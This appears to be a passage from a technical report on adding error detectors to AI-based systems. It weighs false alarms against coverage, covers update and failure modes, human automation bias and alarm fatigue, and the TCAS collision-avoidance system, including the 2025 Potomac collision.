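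Requiring two kinds of evidence before a full stop makes false alarms harder to cause, but the detector will catch fewer real errors. A milder response to weak evidence limits what an attacker can achieve. A security team should test these defences by trying to trigger and disable the detector at a closed site, with the detector connected to the real response.

### Separating the detector from the AI function

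Engineers use the term "freedom from interference" to mean that a fault in one component cannot disturb another. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical uses such as cars and telecommunication networks. A functional safety manager said mixing safety-critical and ordinary software requires safe communication and memory protection between them. An engineer working on automated driving said cars have little computing power to spare, so a monitor must be "very light" and may even need a separate device. The same engineer warned that passing the AI function's results through a "second opinion" reduces the share of real objects that the system reports.

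Another developer objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor", when it should depend on both. Heyn and colleagues recommend giving the AI function safety requirements of its own, which could allow a lighter and faster monitor. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the quoted remarks about overhead all come from one engineer.

In tests by Martín and colleagues, dividing a large graphics processor in hardware kept late answers close to zero for a medium-sized network, but the largest networks still gave some late answers under heavy load. On the small board, giving a large network half of the processor cut its top speed from 33 images a second to 18. A separate computer avoids competition for the processor but adds weight, expense and another device that can fail.

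Even running the detector on a separate computer gives little protection if the main software waits for the detector's answer. The main software needs a time limit after which it treats the detector as failed. Cloudflare says its engineers could have contained the November fault in two places. The bot detector could have fallen back on tested default values when it couldn't read the file, and the traffic software could have let requests through when the bot detector crashed.

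Separation can also reduce coverage. If Falcon ran outside the kernel, it would be less likely to crash Windows but also less able to observe attacks. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but that much work remains before a robust security product can work without a kernel component.

### Updating in stages

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike already released new program versions in stages, starting with their own staff, but they sent detection data to everyone at once because attackers change tactics quickly. CrowdStrike released such files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Both companies have since adopted staged releases for this data too. A new file goes first to a small group of machines, then to more only if crashes and false alarms there stay at normal levels. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and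 stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged release leaves the remaining machines running an older detector for longer. This matters less for a warehouse robot, whose hazards rarely change within hours, than for a tool that defends against new attacks. Staging also catches only faults that appear early. Falcon's faulty code went through a staged release in February, but it caused no trouble for months because no file used the 21st value.

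Switching a detector off can be as risky as updating it. On 5 December 2025, while responding to a newly discovered security hole, Cloudflare's engineers turned off an internal tool for testing detection rules. The change reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had ever used the off switch on that type of rule, and that using it exposed a programming error several years old. Websites accounting for 28% of the company's traffic failed for about 25 minutes. Engineers should therefore test a detector's off switch in advance.

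### Stopping or carrying on without the detector

Designers must decide in advance what the system does when the detector stops working. A system "fails closed" if it stops and "fails open" if it carries on unprotected. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. In a vehicle, stopping can also be dangerous, so both options may carry safety risks.

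If the detector is out of action for t hours, the expected harm of carrying on is

t × f × k × c1,

because the detector would have averted f × k dangerous errors an hour. Take the earlier figures for the warehouse robot: one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, coverage of 90%, and a collision 1,000 times as harmful as an unneeded stop. Carrying on then does 0.09 stops' worth of harm an hour, so it takes about 11 hours to do as much harm as one stop. A robot that stays parked until someone repairs the detector also loses working time, which strengthens the case for carrying on.

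That calculation uses the average error rate, which may be far too low for the moments when detectors fail. An overheated computer or an unusually crowded scene could disable the detector and impair the AI function at the same time. If dangerous errors are 100 times as frequent in such conditions, it takes less than seven minutes for carrying on to become worse than one stop. A compromise is to continue at reduced speed for a limited time, much as Cruise's cars returned to their depot after a tolerable fault in a safety system.

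In its follow-up to the two outages, Cloudflare says its systems will first try to "fail stale", a third option in which they keep using the last working configuration. If there is none, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. The bot detector fails open, so some bots may get through. A robot's learned detector can safely go back to an older version only if engineers have tested that version with the AI function now in use.

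An attacker who disables the detector removes its protection if the system is designed to keep running without it, or halts the whole system if the system is designed to stop when the detector fails.

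## How people change their behaviour when a detector is present

Many AI-based systems rely on a person who watches for errors, such as a safety driver, a pilot or a radiologist. Adding a detector can change how carefully that person looks, whether they react to alarms and which other checks their employer keeps. These changes can be large enough to cancel the detector's benefit, and an assessor who tests only the detector will miss them.

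### Looking less carefully

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared how people with and without an automated aid responded to the same events. Skitka wrote in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that 80 students performed simulated flying tasks. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to press.

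Each student faced 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it stayed silent (an average of 2.44 out of six), while students without it missed 3% of the same events (0.18 out of six). Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

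Even so, the aid improved the overall result, because it was right about the other 88 events. Students with the aid handled about 11 more of those 88 correctly than students without it, and about six fewer of the remaining twelve. The aid would have done more harm than good only if a failure on one of the twelve had been at least 1.8 times as harmful as a failure on one of the 88.

On average, students thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind trust doesn't explain the result. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events.

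In a second experiment, Skitka tried three remedies on 144 students: a second crew member, the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and training. None of them reduced the number of silent events students missed, although the second crew member was also busy with multiplication problems. Training that explained both kinds of mistake reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

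A more recent experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found a similar limit. On the cases that a simulated AI got wrong, people made errors 32% of the time if they had been warned and 35% if they had not, compared with 4% for people working alone. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rates on these cases were 15% with the warning and 24% without it. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead designers because it suggests training as the cure, when training addresses only some of the causes.

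Professionals also follow false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Five other indicators could have shown them that there was no fire, and the same pilots later said that the message alone was not enough to justify a shutdown.

### Doctors with AI aids

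In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from an AI program but that the researchers had made up. These results marked four X-rays with lung cancer as normal. The radiologists failed to request a follow-up scan in 2.7% of their readings of these four X-rays without the AI results, and in 20.7% to 33.0% with them.

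The lowest of these figures came from a session in which the supposed AI drew a box around each region it found suspicious. Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes may have let the radiologists give more attention to the other images, but this session always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement. Each session had only 20 readings, from five readers and four images, and the margin of error for the 33.0% is from about 21% to 47%.

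In mammography studies, readers also found fewer of the cancers that a computer aid had missed when they used the aid. In an older experiment by Alberdi and others, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, readers found 46% of these cancers without the aid and 21% with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a pilot study with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 32% higher without AI than with it.

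Some studies find no such effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to make an effort. Effort seems to matter, because in an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. But the radiologists in the X-ray and mammography studies were experts too, so expertise does not reliably protect against over-reliance.

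A detector might also weaken people's skills over time, which would matter whenever it failed or was withdrawn. The evidence conflicts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI afterwards.

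In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of a similar AI and found no such loss. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they used the AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. The rate for experienced doctors hardly changed. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study can't rule out a modest loss of skill.

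### Ignoring alarms

People who receive many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Aircraft maintenance staff similarly came to ignore most of the fuel-computer messages that appeared on about half of the A340's flights. When the response depends on a person, coverage is at most the share of dangerous errors that the detector flags multiplied by the share of those alarms that the person acts on in time. Suppose a detector flags 60% of dangerous errors and staff act in time on 90% of those alarms, so coverage is at most 54%. If a more sensitive threshold raises the share of errors flagged to 80%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share acted on to 60%, that limit falls to 48%.

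A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raised about seven false alerts for every correct one in an independent test. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that the test, published in 2021, found the tool caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. If 6% of hospital patients develop sepsis, these figures imply that the tool flagged about one patient in six.

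Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

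The burden looks heavier when researchers count alerts instead of patients, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another evaluation of the second version, found about 24 false alerts for each true one, a level it described as probably unsustainable in routine care. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours means fewer alerts, but Wong and colleagues point out that it can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

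Neither evaluation shows how many alerts staff ignored, so they are evidence that the conditions for alarm fatigue existed, but not that it occurred. Wong and colleagues also did not test whether the new version saves lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version.

### Relaxing other checks

Organisations can respond to a new safeguard by weakening the old ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known version of this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). US officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

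Each addition to a safety system can bring a new way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* gives two of Sagan's examples: extra engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all power but more likely to have one explode, and a larger guard force is more likely to include an infiltrator. Sagan also described "social shirking", in which people make less effort because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. An organisation may also overcompensate, taking more risks because it feels better protected. A warehouse with a new detector might run its robots faster or stop assigning someone to watch busy aisles. Either change could add as many dangerous errors as the detector prevents.

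Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects are possible but objects that there is no public data on their strength. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, five succeed 56% of the time and six never succeed. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards then succeed about 92% of the time, and the success rate declines slowly after that. If the reduction is 5%, the success rate approaches 100%.

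Extra protection can even make individuals try harder. Bunn notes that guards who expected to be hopelessly outgunned said they would probably run, and that they might stay if there were more guards. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to look for relaxed checks, but assessors can't use it to predict whether a particular detector will do harm.

Sometimes a tool is meant to remove a check. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calculates what would happen if radiologists no longer read the mammograms that an AI had ruled out. The AI ruled out 223 cancers, of which radiologists had found 141 in ordinary practice. It also flagged 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed. Even if the radiologists found 70% of those 66 with the AI's help, the programme would miss 95 more cancers than before, but they would have about 85,000 fewer mammograms to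 read.

### Where alerts helped

In other studies, people did better with a detector or often corrected it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 17,604 colonoscopies. Endoscopists found precancerous growths in 29.5% of those done with AI and 27.3% of those done without it. The increase came mainly from very small growths, and AI did not significantly change how often endoscopists found advanced ones. Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 randomised trial in an emergency department, where an early-warning system for sepsis helped patients receive antibiotics sooner.

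Radiologists can also be good at overruling an AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* identified 86 cases in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. This count leaves out any case in which most of the radiologists changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one.

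In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists saw the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a first reader's error were about twice as high when the error came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person also increased the share of errors they corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

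Several differences probably explain the better results. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had to inspect the whole bowel anyway, so the AI added to their search rather than replacing it. A false alarm usually required only a second look. In the sepsis trial, the warning also went to pharmacists, who could help get the drugs to the patient. The second readers in the breast-screening study had to review every image and had learned about the AI's common mistakes beforehand.

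The findings also conflict less than they seem, because many of the favourable ones are averages over all cases. Skitka's students too did better on average with the aid, but they missed far more of the events it did not flag.

### Putting people into the comparison

An assessor can combine the person and the detector in one figure:

K = g × r + (1 − g) × u

Here K is the share of dangerous errors that the person and the detector avert together, and g is the share that the detector flags. r is the share of flagged errors that they avert, and u is the share of unflagged errors that the person catches.

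Suppose a supervisor who works alone catches 90% of a robot's dangerous errors. The company adds a detector that flags 70% of them, and the supervisor, now less watchful, notices only 60% without an alarm. Suppose also that the supervisor acts in time on every correct alarm, so r is 1. The total caught then depends on how many of the errors the supervisor notices without an alarm are among the 30% that the detector misses.

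| Silent errors the supervisor catches | Total averted | Change from 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 94 | 4 more |
| 18 of 30 | 88 | 2 fewer |
| 6 of 30 | 76 | 14 fewer |

The supervisor notices 60 errors unprompted in every row, but the detector also flags some of these. In the middle row, the supervisor is equally likely to notice flagged and unflagged errors. The pair then does slightly worse than the supervisor did alone, even though the detector flags 70% of errors. To improve on working alone, the supervisor must catch more than 20 of the 30 unflagged errors.

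Alarm fatigue makes this harder. If the supervisor acts on only 85% of the correct alarms, the detector helps avert 59.5 errors per 100. Even if the supervisor also caught all 30 silent errors, the total would be only 89.5, and the pair would still lose.

In the condition for adding a detector, the improvement over the person working alone replaces the detector's own coverage:

f × (K − h) × c1 > a × c2 + s

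The new term, h, is the share of errors that the person catches without a detector. In the middle row, K − h is −0.02, so the detector increases the risk even before counting false alarms. An assessor who had tested the detector by itself would have used 0.7.

Measuring K and h requires a trial in which the same people work with and without the detector on comparable cases. Half should start with the detector and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The cases must include enough errors that the detector doesn't flag, and these should be its real misses. Errors that a detector misses are often hard for people too. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They may have relied too much on the first reader, or the cancers may have been hard to see, and only a comparison with people working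 alone can separate these explanations.

The trial should also last long enough for people to get used to the detector and its false alarms. Bunn warns that guards know when an exercise is taking place, which probably hides any shirking, and recommends that independent teams design the tests. The company could insert recorded errors into ordinary work where this is safe, some with an alarm and some without. Repeating this every few months would show whether r or u was falling.

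If u is low, it may be worth having people record their own judgement before they see the detector's alarm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A radiologist has time to record a judgement first, but a safety driver with two seconds to brake doesn't, so a designer would need to test other ways of keeping the driver's attention on the road.

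## How aviation judged a collision warning system that can cause collisions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of large airliners about nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, instructs them to climb or descend. These instructions can steer an aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened, so engineers and regulators judge the system by a measure that counts the collisions it causes as well as those it fails to prevent. This makes TCAS a useful precedent, although it guards against the errors of pilots and air traffic controllers, not those of an AI function.

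### How an instruction can cause a collision

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, then projects both aircraft forward at constant speed and direction (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). If they would soon come too close, it issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look outside. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb".

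TCAS chooses the instruction by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay for the pilot's reaction. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, then the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough space. If both aircraft have TCAS, one unit chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do not climb", so that the aircraft move in opposite vertical directions.

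The collision warning system, TCAS, works less well when someone departs from the assumptions behind it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with the one from TCAS. Pilots' procedures give TCAS instructions priority over a controller's, and a controller who learns that a crew is following a TCAS instruction must stop directing that aircraft.

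TCAS instructions can also create a new conflict when every pilot follows them. Tang, Piera and Guasch describe a case with three aircraft in *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model*. The first is cruising at 14,500 feet, the second is descending towards it from 16,000 feet, and the third is climbing slowly from 14,800 feet. TCAS instructs the second to climb and the first to descend, which resolves their conflict. But the second is now climbing towards the third, which can't escape downwards because the first is in the way. Tang and colleagues call this an induced collision. They consider such situations very rare in current traffic but expect more of them as the airspace fills up.

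### The risk ratio

The internationally accepted safety measure for these systems is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) ÷ P(near collision without it)

A near collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Simulators count near collisions instead of actual ones so that they can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions is an actual collision. Counting near collisions leaves the ratio unchanged only if that fraction is the same with and without the system.

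The risk ratio has two parts. Unresolved risk comes from near collisions that happen whether or not the aircraft has the system. Induced risk comes from near collisions that happen only because of it. Both parts are fractions of the near collisions that would happen without the system, so

risk ratio = (1 − k) + induced share,

where k is coverage, as before. The general inequality for adding a detector needs an exchange rate between the harm from a missed error and the harm from a false alarm. The risk ratio doesn't, because both of its parts count the same kind of harm.

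Katz and colleagues report that, in earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one of the two aircraft had it, and by about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) when both had it and both crews followed its instructions.

To illustrate how the first figure could arise, suppose a simulator runs a million encounters twice, once without TCAS and once with it on one aircraft. The split between the two parts in this example is invented.

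| | Near collision with TCAS | No near collision with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Near collision without TCAS** | 100 (unresolved) | 900 (prevented) |
| **No near collision without TCAS** | 25 (induced) | 998,975 |

For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without TCAS, 125 happen with it, a risk ratio of 0.125. Of these, 100 are near collisions that TCAS fails to prevent (the unresolved risk, 0.1) and 25 are ones it causes (the induced risk, 0.025). TCAS therefore causes one near collision for every 36 it prevents.

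Suppose a designer then makes the system more sensitive, so that it leaves 60 near collisions unresolved but induces 90. Coverage rises from 90% to 94%, so an assessor who looked only at coverage would approve the change, even though the risk ratio has worsened to 0.15.

Earlier detection can reduce unresolved risk, while reducing induced risk may require better coordination between aircraft or a change in how pilots respond. The two risks may also differ morally, because the people in an induced collision would have been safe without the system.

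The risk ratio leaves out unnecessary instructions that did not lead to a near collision. Developers measure these separately, by how often the system issues alerts in encounters that were not dangerous. They also count how often it reverses an instruction or makes an aircraft cross the other's altitude. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can make pilots distrust the system, so these counts matter for safety as well as convenience. The 62-fold reduction depends on both crews obeying, so a system that annoys pilots may not achieve its simulated risk ratio in practice.

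### Simulating encounters

The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are. For the models that preceded ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and fitted two linked statistical models to them. One describes how an encounter begins, including combinations such as high altitude with high speed, and the other describes how the aircraft's movements change from one moment to the next. A simulator draws a starting situation from the first model and uses the second to generate the movements that follow.

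Near collisions are so rare that sampling encounters at random is inefficient. If one encounter in a billion led to a near collision, a simulator would need to run billions of encounters to produce a few. Engineers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then give them less weight in the results. If one type makes up 0.1% of real encounters but half of the simulated ones, each near collision of that type counts as 0.002 of a near collision.

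These results leave out some induced collisions. Designers use the models mainly to generate encounters between two aircraft, which can't produce the three-aircraft case that Tang and colleagues describe. The simulated pilots may also follow the system's instructions more reliably than real pilots do.

For these reasons, simulation was only one stage of approval. Before TCAS came into general use, airline pilots tried it in ordinary service, and the trial led to several changes, including a higher minimum altitude for some alerts. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters and later tested the system in ordinary airspace for nine months.

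Regulators and researchers continue to monitor TCAS after deployment. Whenever it issues an instruction, it also broadcasts a report, which they collect along with data on the surrounding traffic. They can use these records to identify flight paths that produce unnecessary alerts, and then change the system, procedures or training.

Mid-air collisions have become much rarer, but the accident record doesn't show how much of the decline is due to TCAS. Katz and colleagues calculate that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Radar, training and air traffic control also improved over that period. The Air Current, an aviation news site, cites a 2024 presentation in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, attributed only part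 of a 90% fall in collision risk to TCAS.

### Replacing hand-written rules with a computed policy

TCAS uses many hand-written if-then rules. Unnecessary alerts increased as traffic grew, but engineers found them hard to reduce because changing one rule could affect the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict. ACAS X replaces these rules with a table that lists, for each situation, a numerical penalty for every possible instruction and for giving no instruction. The system selects the option with the lowest penalty.

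For vertical manoeuvres, a situation consists of five things: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Designers assign a large cost to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A computer then fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision:

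cost of an option now = its immediate cost + Σ P(next situation) × lowest cost from there

The sum covers all the situations that could follow. Their probabilities account for unpredictable movements by the other aircraft and slow reactions by the pilot. In flight, the sensor readings don't determine the exact situation, so the system averages the costs over the situations that fit them.

An invented example shows how the penalties designers assign to collisions and instructions affect when the system acts. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an instruction has a penalty of 100. Two aircraft are approaching at nearly the same altitude. If the system issues an instruction now, a 0.2% chance of collision remains, so the expected penalty is 100 + 20 = 120. If it waits five seconds, there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft drifts clear and no instruction is necessary. Otherwise,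 it issues a late instruction, which leaves a 1% chance of collision. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × (100 + 100) = 60, so the system waits. If the designers had set the collision penalty at 100,000, the expected penalty would be 300 for an immediate instruction and 330 for waiting, so the system would issue the instruction immediately.

The computer finds the best policy for a given set of penalties, but people have to choose the penalties. For ACAS X, this took 15 months of adjusting the logic and rerunning the simulations. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations were among those with a stake in how the penalties were balanced.

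The new logic, ACAS Xa, appears to be safer than TCAS and to issue fewer alerts. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA studies in which it improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. If "20%" means 20% fewer near collisions, the 125 in the worked example would fall to 100. A standards body completed the specification in 2018, and European regulators accepted it only in March 2025. No airline was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB report came out, and no rule requires airlines to switch.

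### The collision in Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with a US Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, just before the jet was due to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The main causes were outside the warning system. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA's helicopter route ran directly under an approach path without enough protection against a collision, and the FAA had not acted on data showing repeated close encounters.

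The jet's TCAS gave its pilots a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. The advisory did not include the helicopter's position, which the pilots would have had to find on a display. No instruction followed, because TCAS blocks instructions when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet or climbing below 1,100 feet. Wagner's presentation to the NTSB board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), concludes that TCAS worked as designed.

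Airline procedures told the crew to look for the traffic but not to manoeuvre because of an advisory alone. The crew were also turning onto their final approach at night, in gusty wind. Investigators later had two crews fly the same approach in a simulator and gave them an advisory at about the same place. One captain began looking for traffic, found the aircraft was too high and abandoned the landing. The pilots in Washington did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact.

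Pilots may not know when the system has stopped protecting them. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving instructions, and only one answered correctly.

Two other warnings were of little help. The helicopter's crew carried tablets with an app that could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision. The app also gives audible alerts, but the crew's helmets couldn't receive sound from the tablets. In the control tower, an automatic conflict alert sounded, and the controller responded about six seconds later. Similar alerts had been audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the previous half hour. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these tower alerts are nuisances, which could make controllers slower to react to a real one.

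### Why TCAS is silent near the ground

Wagner describes the altitude limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts. According to a footnote in the NTSB's report, under the original limits, aircraft waiting to take off triggered instructions in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts can be filtered out, but nobody adjusted the limits.

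FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, gives a second reason for the limits, which is that they are meant to reduce the danger of evasive manoeuvres close to the ground. The first reason concerns the number of false alarms, a, and the second concerns the harm from each, c2, so the two are compatible. Better transponders weaken only the first reason. The danger near the ground is most serious for instructions to descend, and TCAS already stops issuing those at a slightly higher altitude than other instructions. A climb during an approach is less worrying, since pilots regularly practise abandoning a landing, but it could still bring an aircraft into the path of departing traffic.

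A collision warning system with a fixed altitude limit gives no instructions below it, however clear the danger is. ACAS Xa moved to a computed policy but kept the same altitude limits as TCAS. According to Wagner, it would have issued a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier in Washington, but no instruction.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the Washington encounter for the NTSB at least 100 times for each of several systems, varying the errors in the position data. The simulated pilots ignored advisories but followed instructions after a five-second delay.

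| System | Reduction in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Draft helicopter version (ACAS Xr) in the helicopter, TCAS limits unchanged | More than 50% |

These results show that lower limits could have helped in Washington, but not that they would make flying safer overall. Every simulated run was a version of an actual encounter that ended in a collision, so the test can show how many near collisions the lower limits would prevent, but hardly any that they would induce. To calculate a risk ratio for the new limits, researchers would also have to simulate the far more numerous low approaches in which the aircraft would have missed each other, and count the unnecessary climbs.

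### False instructions at the same airport

An incident about a month later showed one way lower limits could do harm. On 1 March 2025, aircraft near the same airport began receiving TCAS instructions to avoid traffic that did not exist. In a letter, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) reported ten false instructions and three abandoned landings that week.

According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the US Secret Service had activated nearby, outside the agreed operating limits. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's acting head, at a Senate hearing, confirmed a senator's similar account that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing such equipment on the frequency band TCAS uses. The Secret Service denied testing on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

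Simulated encounters based on radar tracks would not have revealed this problem, because it came from radio interference, not the way aircraft move. The existing limits would have blocked any false instruction to an aircraft descending below 900 feet. If the limit had been 300 feet, the same interference could have made crews climb suddenly seconds before landing.

### What has happened to the altitude limits

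In January 2026, the NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate whether lower limits for ACAS Xa are feasible. If the evaluation finds them safe, the NTSB wants the FAA to require the modified system on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. Evaluating lower limits first makes sense because the Washington simulations had examined only their benefit.

An evaluation of changes to low-altitude alerts has begun. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* describes a team that the standards body RTCA set up after the collision to study the changes. To support this work, NASA presented 11 scenarios to 12 pilots and asked for their opinions. The proposed changes would lower the altitude limit for these alerts from 900 feet to 500 on approach and from 1,100 feet to 400 on departure.

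A limit of 500 feet might not have been low enough in Washington. If the jet was descending at a typical 700 feet a minute, it passed 500 feet about 17 seconds before the collision. At the lowest altitudes where TCAS gives instructions, it gives them about 15 seconds before the predicted closest approach, according to the thresholds listed by Tang and colleagues. The new limit would probably have blocked the instruction, because the jet would have passed below 500 feet a second or two before the instruction was due.

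The NTSB objected that an early version of the ALERT Act, a House bill, did not fully implement the NTSB's recommendation because it would only have required a committee to consider the results of the evaluation. A revised version from March 2026 would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate the hazards and benefits of changing the limits, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026).

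The FAA does not appear to have changed the limits yet. In September, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). That dispute centred on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. It could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did. On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee announced that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on a bill to require ADS-B In (*Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). ADS-B In alerts show pilots where other aircraft are but don't instruct them to climb or descend, so a false alert should do less harm near the ground than a false TCAS instruction.

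## Deciding whether to deploy the detector and when to withdraw it

A company deciding whether to deploy a detector has to estimate how many people would get hurt with it and without it. It has to repeat the estimate whenever the AI function changes, because a detector that once prevented injuries can start to cause more than it prevents, even if nobody has altered it.

### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs small driverless delivery vehicles that make one dangerous error per 10,000 hours of driving. Half of these errors would injure someone if not averted, and the rest would only damage property, which is outside this example.

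The company is considering a detector with 80% coverage that triggers a hard stop at every alarm. It would cause one unneeded hard stop every 50 hours. One in 1,000 of these stops injures someone, typically the driver of the car behind.

In 100,000 hours, the AI function makes ten dangerous errors, which injure five people if there is no detector. With the detector, the errors injure one person, but the 2,000 unneeded stops injure two others. The total falls from five to three, so the company should add the detector. In the condition f × k × c1 > a × c2 + s, the left side is four injuries and, if the detector has no other faults, the right side is two.

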